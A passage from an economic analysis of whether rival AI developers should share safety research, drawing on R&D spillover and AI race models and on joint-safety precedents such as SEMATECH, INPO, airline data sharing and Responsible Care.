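*A* is the cost before any research, and *β* is the fraction of firm 2's cost reduction that firm 1 also gets for free. *β* ranges from 0, where a firm gains nothing from its rival's research, to 1, where it gains as much as from its own. An amount *x* of research costs *γx*²/2, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. Customers pay a price of *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the two firms' total output, so the price falls as they produce more.

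The way to solve the model is to start with the production decision. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For firm 1, that output is:

*q*₁ = [(*a* − *A*) + (2 − *β*)*x*₁ + (2*β* − 1)*x*₂] / 3*b*

The last term is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. Each unit of that research lowers firm 1's cost by *β* and firm 2's own cost by a full unit. The first reduction raises firm 1's output, while the second lowers it, because firm 2 produces more and leaves less of the market for firm 1. A firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the net effect is 2*β* − 1, which is positive only if *β* is more than one half.

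A firm that acts alone cares only about how its research affects its own output, a factor of 2 − *β*. Firms that set research jointly also count the effect on the other firm, so the factor becomes (2 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1), or 1 + *β*. This gives two formulas for the research each firm does:

Alone: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)]

Jointly: *x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / [4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²]

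For example, suppose that *a* is 30, *A* is 20, *b* is 1 and *γ* is 2.

| Spillover (*β*) | How the firms set research | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Alone | 1.75 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | Jointly | 3.13 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| 0.2 | Alone | 2.63 | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | Jointly | 1.59 | 22.1 | 13.2 |

With a spillover of 0.8, firms acting alone do too little research because most of the benefit also goes to a competitor. If they decide together, this no longer deters them, and research rises by nearly 80%. With a spillover of 0.2, research is mainly a way to take customers from the other firm, so firms that decide together cut it by 40%, much as two rival shops might agree to cut their advertising. With a spillover of 0.5, firms do the same amount of research either way.

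Joint research raises profits in both cases, but customers pay more when the spillover is low. So the fact that companies want to cooperate is not evidence that the public will benefit.

If the firms also agree on how much to produce, customers do worse in the high-spillover case. Research rises further, to 3.78 per firm, but the price rises to 21.6, more than customers would pay with no cooperation. This is the economic argument for limiting collaboration to the pre-competitive stage.

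The spillover also depends on what the firms study and how they organise the work. In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that basic research probably spills over more than work on a particular product. They add that an agreement can raise the spillover among its members, to as much as 1 if the firms communicate perfectly and use everything they learn. In the example, if pooling results raised *β* from 0.2 to 1, each firm would do 4 units of research, compared with 2.63 if it worked alone. So a laboratory where rivals exchange results could increase research even where agreeing only on budgets would reduce it.

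Real firms usually keep some research private. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* extends the model to firms that run joint and private projects side by side. Information they exchange for the joint project also improves their private research, which is the simplest form of leakage. With two firms, joint research makes up 20% to 80% of all research, and its share grows with the spillover.

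d'Aspremont and Jacquemin themselves warned that their model leaves out many crucial aspects of research. For AI safety, the most important omission is accidents.

### A condition for sharing safety work

In the model, a rival's research can hurt a firm by making the rival more competitive. Safety research often has much less of this effect. It mainly makes accidents less likely, and a bad enough accident would hurt the whole industry. Governments might impose emergency rules on every developer, and customers might stop trusting AI agents, whoever made them. A company can therefore gain from a rival's safety research even if it never sees the results.

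Government attention already spreads from one company to others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos model could find long-hidden flaws in widely used software, the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for the industry, even though the model was unreleased.

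A company that cares only about profit should share a piece of safety work if:

(*L* × *d*) + *V* > *K* + *H*

- *L* is what the company would lose if the rival had an accident.
- *d* is how much the shared work lowers the probability of that accident.
- *V* is the value of whatever the company receives in return.
- *K* is leakage, measured as the profit the company loses because the shared work helps the rival compete.
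- *H* is the handling cost, such as legal review and the time of the engineers who explain the method.

Suppose an accident at a rival would cost a company $2 billion, and sharing a safety method with that rival would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The reduction is worth $20 million to the company. If leakage costs it $5 million and handling costs $2 million, the company gains $13 million by sharing, even if the rival shares nothing in return.

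If leakage costs $30 million instead, the company loses $12 million by sharing. It should refuse unless the rival offers safety work worth more than $12 million, or the method lowers the probability by more than 1.6 points. These numbers are invented, and no developer has published its own estimates. Still, they suggest that leakage can determine whether sharing is worthwhile, even when a company has a lot to lose from a rival's accident.

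The loss *L* can also be negative. If a rival's chatbot gives bad medical advice, some of its customers may switch to a company that kept its safety method to itself, and that company will profit. Companies therefore have the most reason to share work on preventing accidents serious enough to discredit the whole industry, and less reason to share work on ordinary reliability, where a better record wins customers.

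Society has more reason to want sharing than the company does. If the accident would also do $50 billion of damage to people outside the industry, lowering its probability by one point would be worth another $500 million to them. Most of the $30 million of leakage is profit that moves from one company to another. A government or donor could pay the company a little over $12 million to share, which is far less than the public would gain. The main exception is work that would also speed up dangerous capabilities, because that leakage harms the public too.

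### Free riding

So far we have assumed that the company already has the method. But someone has to pay to develop it, and each company would prefer that another company did.

Suppose four developers could use a new method that would cost $150 million to develop. Each developer that adopts it avoids $50 million of expected losses from its own accidents and saves each of the other three $20 million. If all four adopt it, each gains $110 million before development costs. No developer would pay the full cost alone, since it would lose $40 million. But if the four split the cost, each pays $37.5 million and has a net gain of $72.5 million.

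The trouble starts when one company stays out, leaving the other three to pay $50 million each.

| Arrangement | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to the company that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| All four pay | $72.5 million | (nobody stays out) |
| Three pay and share with the fourth | $60 million | $110 million |
| Three pay and exclude the fourth | $40 million | $60 million |

A company that expects to receive the method anyway does best by not paying. It would pay if it believed it would otherwise be excluded, because joining is worth $72.5 million and exclusion only $60 million. But once the method exists, excluding the company would cost each of the three payers $20 million, since the fourth company's models would be more likely to cause an accident that hurts them all. The company that stayed out can work this out, so it has reason to doubt the threat. In most research ventures, members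 can withhold the results from anyone who didn't pay, but with safety research, doing so would raise their own risk.

The members could withhold something else that the company values, or a government could make everyone pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes one way a government could do this. If the law required developers to insure themselves through a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), they would all, in effect, have to take part in a joint venture on safety research.

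Free riding is less of a problem when one company would gain enough from the work to pay for it by itself. If the method cost $100 million, any of the four developers would gain a net $10 million by developing it alone and giving it away. But each would still have a reason to wait for another to go first, so all four might end up waiting.

### Rivals that use added safety to move faster

A rival may also respond to a safety method by taking more risks elsewhere, which economists call risk compensation. A company that gets a better monitor for its agents might give those agents more access, or release its next model a month sooner.

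Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. In the model, companies trade safety against performance, and a breakthrough lets them have more safety at any level of performance. Companies competing to be first may use the breakthrough to build riskier, more powerful systems, which can cancel the entire safety improvement.

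In the sharing condition, risk compensation reduces *d*. If the rival uses up half the added safety by moving faster, the probability of an accident falls by only half a percentage point, and the benefit drops from $20 million to $10 million. Sharing is still worthwhile in the low-leakage example, where the costs are $7 million. If the rival uses up three quarters, the benefit is $5 million and sharing loses money. The actual loss would probably be larger, because a rival that releases its models sooner will also take more customers.

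Risk compensation is strongest in the model when companies already hold back somewhat for the sake of safety. A company reckless enough to build the most powerful system it can has no more performance to gain, so any added safety reduces the risk. Oddly, a small safety improvement may therefore do more good at a careless rival than at a fairly careful one. Modeling Cooperation notes that this assumes the safety method doesn't also help researchers build more powerful systems. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, since developers can usually make a system more capable by spending more on computing power.

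The strength of this effect in practice is hard to predict. A company is more likely to take extra risks when it can see that a method has made it safer, so a fix for a danger it hadn't noticed should lead to less extra risk-taking than a well-publicised new safeguard. A limit on speed that applied to every company would also reduce the effect.

### Firms too far behind to use the work

Sharing safety research helps only if the recipient can use it. Economists call the ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". A firm builds much of this capacity by doing similar research itself.

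A developer without its own safety team may not be able to tell whether a training method that worked on someone else's model will work on its own model. A method for catching misbehaviour in long agentic tasks is hard to test without a model that can do such tasks. A company short of chips also might not have enough computing power for the kind of monitoring OpenAI used, which added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

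In the low-leakage example, if the rival has only a one-in-four chance of putting the method to use, the expected benefit falls to $5 million and sharing is no longer worth it. The company could improve the odds by handing over working code or lending engineers for a few months, but that would raise the handling cost and probably the leakage. Engineers who work closely with a rival will discuss how both companies train their models.

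A firm that is far behind in capability may have less dangerous models, so sharing safety work with it would remove less risk. That is a weak reason not to share if the firm is catching up quickly. A firm that lags in safety but is close to the frontier in capability is a very good candidate to receive safety work, because its accidents could be as bad as the leader's and it has the models and staff to use it.

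The size of the gap between rivals also affects whether they can make a deal. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader in a dangerous technology shares other discoveries with a laggard, which agrees in return not to pursue the dangerous one. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. When being ahead is very valuable, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Two developers a month apart may both think they can win, so neither has much reason to accept a deal that leaves it in second place.

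### What rivals know about each other

Companies that work together on safety also learn how far along the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which that knowledge can be dangerous.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

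Suppose none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *t* raises its chance of winning by *t*/*µ*. Winning, compared with letting another team win, is worth *s* × *e*. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *t* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

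*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the enmity between teams (*e*) and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (*µ*) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. The race becomes safer if there is less enmity or if skill matters more.

Armstrong and his co-authors solved the model again for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams, the chance of disaster is:

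| What the teams know | High enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *µ* = 2) | Lower enmity, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest in both columns when they know nothing about capability, including their own. A leader who sees a close rival will cut precautions to stay ahead, but a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting them would change the result. Which of the other two rows is safer depends on how much skill matters. When teams know only their own capability, only those that know they are weak take big risks. If skill matters a lot, a weak team seldom wins, so private knowledge is safer than public knowledge. If skill matters little, all the teams are weak and take large risks, so public knowledge is safer.

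The result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a two-player version. If the players' scores differ by *g*, the one in front wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*)), where a larger *m* means small leads count for more. In the case they illustrate, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 wins around 65% of the time. When *m* is lower, luck matters more and public knowledge is safer, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less and those who are close gain less by cutting corners. Frontier developers can't be sure which of their training runs will succeed, so a version with luck probably fits them better.

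Emery-Xu and his co-authors also found a form of free riding within the race. In the original model, only the winner's precautions matter. If both players run risky tests during the race, the loser's precautions matter too, and each player gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When neither player knows its capability and losing is as bad as a disaster, making both players' precautions matter equally halves the safety each chooses, unless that level was at or near the maximum in the original model.

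In both models, players choose their level of safety once, so they can't respond to what the other does later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their pace of capability research at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, equally capable firms pause once they are ahead of safety research, but a firm that is behind its rival keeps going until it catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

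Suppose that two rival firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and by 5% if both advanced only as fast as safety research. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off holding back once that risk is above 5% a year.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one of them can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, so it has more reason to break an understanding between them. The apparent conflict with the 2013 result comes mostly from whether firms can respond to each other. A company that knows a rival is close can be provoked into cutting corners, but it can also be deterred from speeding up if the rival would see it. Companies that only want to exchange safety methods can therefore keep their progress towards the next model private, but companies that want to slow down together have to share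 it, because each needs to know that the others are really slowing down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the work on computing power described earlier by modelling a race among three companies that share the risk of catastrophe. Each company gets the full advantage of arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main scenario, which again uses illustrative figures, the race takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all the companies followed the common rule that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to about 54%.

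In the same model, if every company published all its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead of the others. This is nearly the reverse of the usual advice to share safety work and keep capability work secret. But the result requires immediate and complete publication, which no company practises, and partial openness might instead help everyone go faster. Gan also points out that foreign rivals would get the findings.

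### When cooperation is likely to last

With $30 million of leakage, sharing can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would be better off if both shared, but each does better by not sharing, whatever the other does. Suppose each company loses $12 million by sharing, as before, and gains $25 million from what it receives. If both share, each gains $13 million, but either could gain the full $25 million by taking the other's work and sharing nothing.

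| | The rival shares | The rival doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| The company shares | Gains $13 million | Loses $12 million |
| The company doesn't share | Gains $25 million | Gains nothing |

With $5 million of leakage, each company gains $13 million by sharing, whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals can cooperate on safety is probably about which of these two cases is more common.

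Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used the same kind of table to study when AI companies would develop their systems responsibly. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which apply to sharing safety work as follows:

| Condition | What it would mean for sharing safety work |
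|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to hand over useful work |
| Shared upside | The companies have methods that the others lack |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it shares and gets nothing back |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by taking without giving |
| Shared downside | All of them would suffer if nobody shared |

Trust alone would not solve the problem in the example. Even a company that is certain its rival will share gains $25 million by withholding its own work, compared with $13 million by sharing it. Now suppose the two companies agree that either one pays a $20 million penalty if it takes without giving. Taking without giving is then worth only $5 million, so trust starts to matter, and a company should share if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other will.

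Repeated exchanges can work without a penalty. If a company that holds back never receives anything from its partner again, it gains $12 million once and gives up $13 million in every later round. Honest sharing pays if, after each round, the chance of another is above 48%. This is a reason to exchange many small pieces of work instead of one large one. Askell and colleagues similarly recommend increasing openness gradually, because no single step then offers a large reward for cheating. They also warn that very fast progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. A developer that expects to pull permanently ahead next year has little reason to protect future exchanges.

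Close competition makes cooperation harder too, because a small advantage can decide who leads. In 2018 OpenAI tried to address this by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A promise like that would reduce the reward for cutting corners if rivals believed it. Today's frontier companies are often only months apart, so one could gain a lot by not cooperating when the others do. But shared risk gives them a reason to cooperate, since many of their own staff now say that a disaster would affect everyone.

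*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on such races, in which paired volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if the player went on to win or tie. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

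The other player's behavior did seem to matter. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, with odds roughly 80 to 90% higher. Falling behind tended to have the same effect, and being ahead made people more careful. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers looked for the patterns after their original predictions had failed, and because the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt everyone else. Still, they fit the idea that companies copy each other's recklessness. Companies might also copy each other's restraint, since players were more likely to switch to playing safe when their opponent had just done so.

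## Joint research and safety sharing in other industries

Firms in several other industries have pooled research or safety information while competing for the same customers. Researchers have studied whether this sharing made an industry safer or more efficient, but they have much less often studied whether the firms that shared lost ground to competitors.

### SEMATECH: shared factory methods

By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies were taking the chip market from American ones. In response, 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up a joint research organisation called SEMATECH in 1987. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later told a meeting at the National Academies that the American firms had been very independent until then. The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million.

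Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers for 6 to 30 months at a time, and these engineers made up more than half of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas. The members shared ways of making chips, such as how to test new machines, lay out a factory and reduce defects. They kept their chip designs to themselves and continued their own research.

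SEMATECH increasingly worked through the companies that supplied chipmaking machines. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with these companies, up from under $30 million two years earlier. This probably limited how much know-how leaked between members, because a member could buy a better machine without learning how its rivals used theirs.

SEMATECH did little policing. Members could see for themselves whether a machine worked, and any of them could leave with two years' notice. At first, SEMATECH made non-members wait a year for new equipment and two years for licences to its knowledge, but it dropped both rules after outsiders objected. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the money was going to equipment makers instead of research on more advanced chips.

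Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared six SEMATECH members with 65 other firms classed as chip makers, using accounts from 1970 to 1993. They adjusted for each firm's age and usual level of research, and for good and bad years in the industry. After SEMATECH began, members' research spending was lower than expected by 1 to 1.8% of sales. An estimate near the middle of that range puts the saving at about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending.

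Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly stopped paying separately for the same work. The $300 million is what they saved after paying dues of up to $100 million, so their own research spending fell by roughly $400 million, or about $2 for every dollar SEMATECH spent. If all 14 firms had been duplicating everything SEMATECH did, each dollar could have replaced $14 of their own spending. On these figures, the members did duplicate some research, but most of their research did not overlap.

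However, Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran Irwin and Klenow's analysis and found substantial errors. One estimate, originally printed as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, came out as 0.01, and 12 of the 71 firms did not make chips. With more firms and five more years of data, Flamm and Wang still thought that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research somewhat, but they could not say by how much. They also pointed out that a fall in spending does not prove that firms had cut duplication. Firms that plan research together may agree to do less of it, as the model of joint research predicts when spillovers are low. This distinction would matter a great deal in AI safety, where the worry is that companies do too little research.

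Flamm and Wang put more weight on what members did when the government subsidy ended in 1996. The members kept paying, and paid more than before, so they must have found SEMATECH useful.

SEMATECH members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to non-members', so sharing evidently did not hurt them as a group. It is less clear whether any member lost ground to another. The nearest evidence is a 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise. When SEMATECH announced technical progress, share prices rose at members that also built computers, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved at specialised chip makers such as Intel.

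### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors' engineers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account, Joseph Rees found that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards, the utilities realised that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

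The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* describes INPO's inspections at the time. A team of about 20 visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report.

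INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. INPO also posted useful lessons, without plant names, on a private website for the industry. It withheld the full reports from the public and from other utilities.

Besides embarrassment, utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure. Their mutual insurer considered INPO's grades when setting premiums and charged well-run sites less, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, could close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but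 the plant stayed open until the NRC shut it in 1987. An industry panel assembled by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, gives more credit to liability law, which required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant cost more than that plant's insurance would pay. This gave the utilities a direct interest in one another's safety, but the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor in 1979, so the fear of losing their licences was probably a stronger motive.

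By 2010, emergency shutdowns were much rarer, and the industry had cut its rate of radiation accidents to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. It is hard to know how much INPO contributed to these improvements, because every utility joined and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The oil spill commission wrote only that INPO "does appear to have helped". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

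Nobody seems to have measured whether utilities lost business to competitors by sharing safety information. Most had no competitors in 1979, because each supplied its own region at prices set by the state. INPO survived when some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which suggests that sharing did little commercial harm. But utilities all sell the same electricity, so sharing knowledge about reactor safety does not give a competitor a better product.

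### Airlines: shared flight data and reports of mistakes

Airlines compete fiercely but share more safety information than almost any other industry. In 1997 the industry and its American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to find dangers before they caused accidents. About ten years later, they added a pooled database called ASIAS. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the airlines and other operators contributing data to ASIAS carried out 99% of American commercial airline operations.

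The database combines flight data with reports that pilots, mechanics and others file about their own mistakes. In one case, pilots had begun to distrust the alarm that warns them when they are too close to the ground, because it sometimes sounded when there was no danger. Analysts used the shared data to work out what set off the false alarms, and CAST made two changes that reduced them.

Airlines keep their prices and plans out of the system, and they see industry-wide results rather than a named competitor's records. The FAA does not punish people for honest mistakes they report, though it still acts against recklessness. Some operators still hesitate to join. The Flight Safety Foundation found that business aircraft operators feared misuse of their data and wondered what they would get in return. In 2015, Congress gave companies some protection comparable to the FAA's when they share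 information about cyber threats.

CAST's safety measures are voluntary, but FAA inspectors check whether airlines have considered the risks CAST identifies. Airlines that have not considered them may face more inspections.

The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, which the FAA partly credits to new aircraft and regulations. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that the worldwide risk has halved roughly every decade, from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, so a 50% fall would have been normal for the decade. Safety sharing may well explain part of the larger American fall, but fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the percentage considerably.

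Shared data also has to reach someone who will act on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and the helicopter's crew of three (InTravel Report, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board then counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane near the airport had been less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Records of these occasions already existed before the collision, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

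There appears to be no study of whether airlines lost customers to rivals by taking part. Such losses seem unlikely, since passengers mostly choose flights by price and schedule, and airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their competitors.

### The SNP Consortium: publishing everything at once

In 1999, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, set up the SNP Consortium to look for single-nucleotide polymorphisms, places where one letter of DNA commonly differs between people. Researchers use these as markers to find genes linked to disease. The companies feared that smaller firms would patent the markers and charge for using them. Each company contributed about $3 million and the Trust $14 million.

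University laboratories and research institutes did most of the work, and the consortium released the results to everyone at the same time, including companies that had paid nothing. It also filed patent applications to record the date of its discoveries, then let the applications lapse, so nobody else could patent the same markers. The members kept their drug research private, including which markers they studied and why. The consortium needed little policing because the shared results were public and no member saw them early.

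The SNP Consortium aimed to find 300,000 genetic markers in two years. In February 2001, it and the public Human Genome Project published a combined map of 1.42 million. The map is good evidence of scientific output, but it doesn't show whether members developed drugs faster or lost ground to companies that used the data for free. Since nobody got the data first, a member was unlikely to lose more than its $3 million contribution. Each company gained enough to justify a small payment even if others paid nothing, so free riding didn't stop the project.

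### Car makers: an agreement to wait

American car makers started working together on exhaust pollution in 1953, and from 1955 they let one another use their patents on control devices without charge. But in January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to delay the devices. It alleged that they had agreed to fit devices only on dates acceptable to all of them, to limit publicity about their research, and to restrict what they would pay for outsiders' patents.

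No outsider supervised the agreement. The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court measured the delay. The best evidence of it comes from California, where the car makers had told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers were then able to fit their own controls a year earlier than they had said they could.

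The alleged agreement stopped any member from getting ahead, so none had to worry about losing ground. Pollution controls added to the cost of a car and attracted few buyers, unlike the cost-cutting research in the model of joint research, so the members could profit most by waiting together. AI developers would face the same temptation with any safety measure that carries a large alignment tax.

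### Responsible Care: standards without inspectors

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies fell sharply. The industry's main American trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, to take part. Members exchanged advice at workshops and adopted codes covering more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to waste.

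The codes required a firm to reduce its pollution but left it to decide by how much. Firms graded their own progress and sent the results to the association, and no outsider had to check them. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for failing to meet the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with emissions data that American factories must report to the government. Their sample covered about 1,500 firms and 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each factory's total with the level expected for its size and type of product.

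Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, but members continued at about the same pace as before.

King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse. When they allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly. But none of their tests showed that joining helped. The study did not cover accidents, so members may have done better at preventing leaks and explosions.

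Chemical companies did gain financially from Responsible Care. King and his colleagues found that an accident at one firm usually lowered the share prices of others, and that these losses became much smaller once the programme began, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. This may have weakened the programme, since each firm had less to lose from a competitor's accident. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

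### What the successes had in common

All six groups faced a common threat, so a threat alone can't explain why some did better than others. Whether members could escape the threat without solving the underlying problem seems to matter more.

| Case | Threat to all members | Could they escape it without doing the work? | Who could tell whether they had done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Better Japanese factories | No | Members, by using the machines |
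| Nuclear power | Closure after another accident | Not for long | INPO's inspectors and the NRC |
| Airlines | Passengers afraid to fly | Not for long | The FAA |
| SNP Consortium | Other firms' patents | No | Anyone, because the results were public |
| Car makers | Pollution rules | Yes, by delaying the rules | Independent suppliers, eventually |
| Responsible Care | Public anger and new laws | Partly, by improving their image | Few people, before King and Lenox |

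In the four successes, someone could also check the work. Checking was easy for SEMATECH and the SNP Consortium because users quickly find out whether a machine or a genetic marker is any good. Safety is harder to judge from the outside, so nuclear power and aviation needed inspectors. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King likewise concludes that effective programmes have an outside power to discipline members, clear and impartial evaluation and, often, third-party checks.

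The successful groups also mostly chose to share things that did little to win customers from one another, so the firms had little to lose. This helps explain why evidence on competitive losses is so scarce. It also means that their experience is a poor guide to sharing a method that a rival would badly want.

### How far these conditions hold for AI

Frontier AI has few developers, which should make cooperation easier. INPO's president could discuss every grade with 26 chief executives at one meeting. A similar meeting of frontier developers would be smaller, and the others would easily notice if one contributed nothing. But having few companies also made it easier for the car makers to agree on a delay. A group of leading developers would also leave out other companies whose models might cause an accident.

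Fast change is a bigger problem for inspection than for joint research. Chip technology changed quickly, and SEMATECH coped by revising its programme every few years. INPO could reasonably leave two years between visits because the plants it inspected used a small number of known designs. An AI developer can replace its main model several times in two years, so inspectors would need to be there almost continuously. The oil spill commission had a similar but milder concern about drilling, because companies kept moving to new places and using new equipment.

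Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in nuclear power, where utilities had few trade secrets in how they ran a reactor. An inspector looking for the cause of an AI model's bad behaviour may need to know how the company trained it. The official in charge of American offshore drilling warned in 2010 that oil companies might not join a body like INPO if its inspections revealed confidential technology. Lending staff to inspect a competitor, which worked well for INPO, would be especially risky in AI. The airline model is easier to copy because a description of what went wrong usually reveals less than a training method would.

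AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety. Airlines can count deaths, and nuclear plants can count emergency shutdowns. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report the same chemicals every year. Even a precise measure can mislead if it covers the wrong danger. BP said its rates of injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% between 1999 and 2009. During that time, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and in 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had concentrated on ordinary workplace injuries and neglected the risk of a major accident. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by counting offensive answers while its agents became harder to control.

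The lack of a strong regulator may be the most serious difference. INPO had the NRC behind it, and CAST has the FAA, but the United States has no agency that licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The oil spill commission gives two examples of industries policing themselves with too little government oversight. In 2004, American regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which the regulators abandoned as a failure during the 2008 financial crisis. Electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

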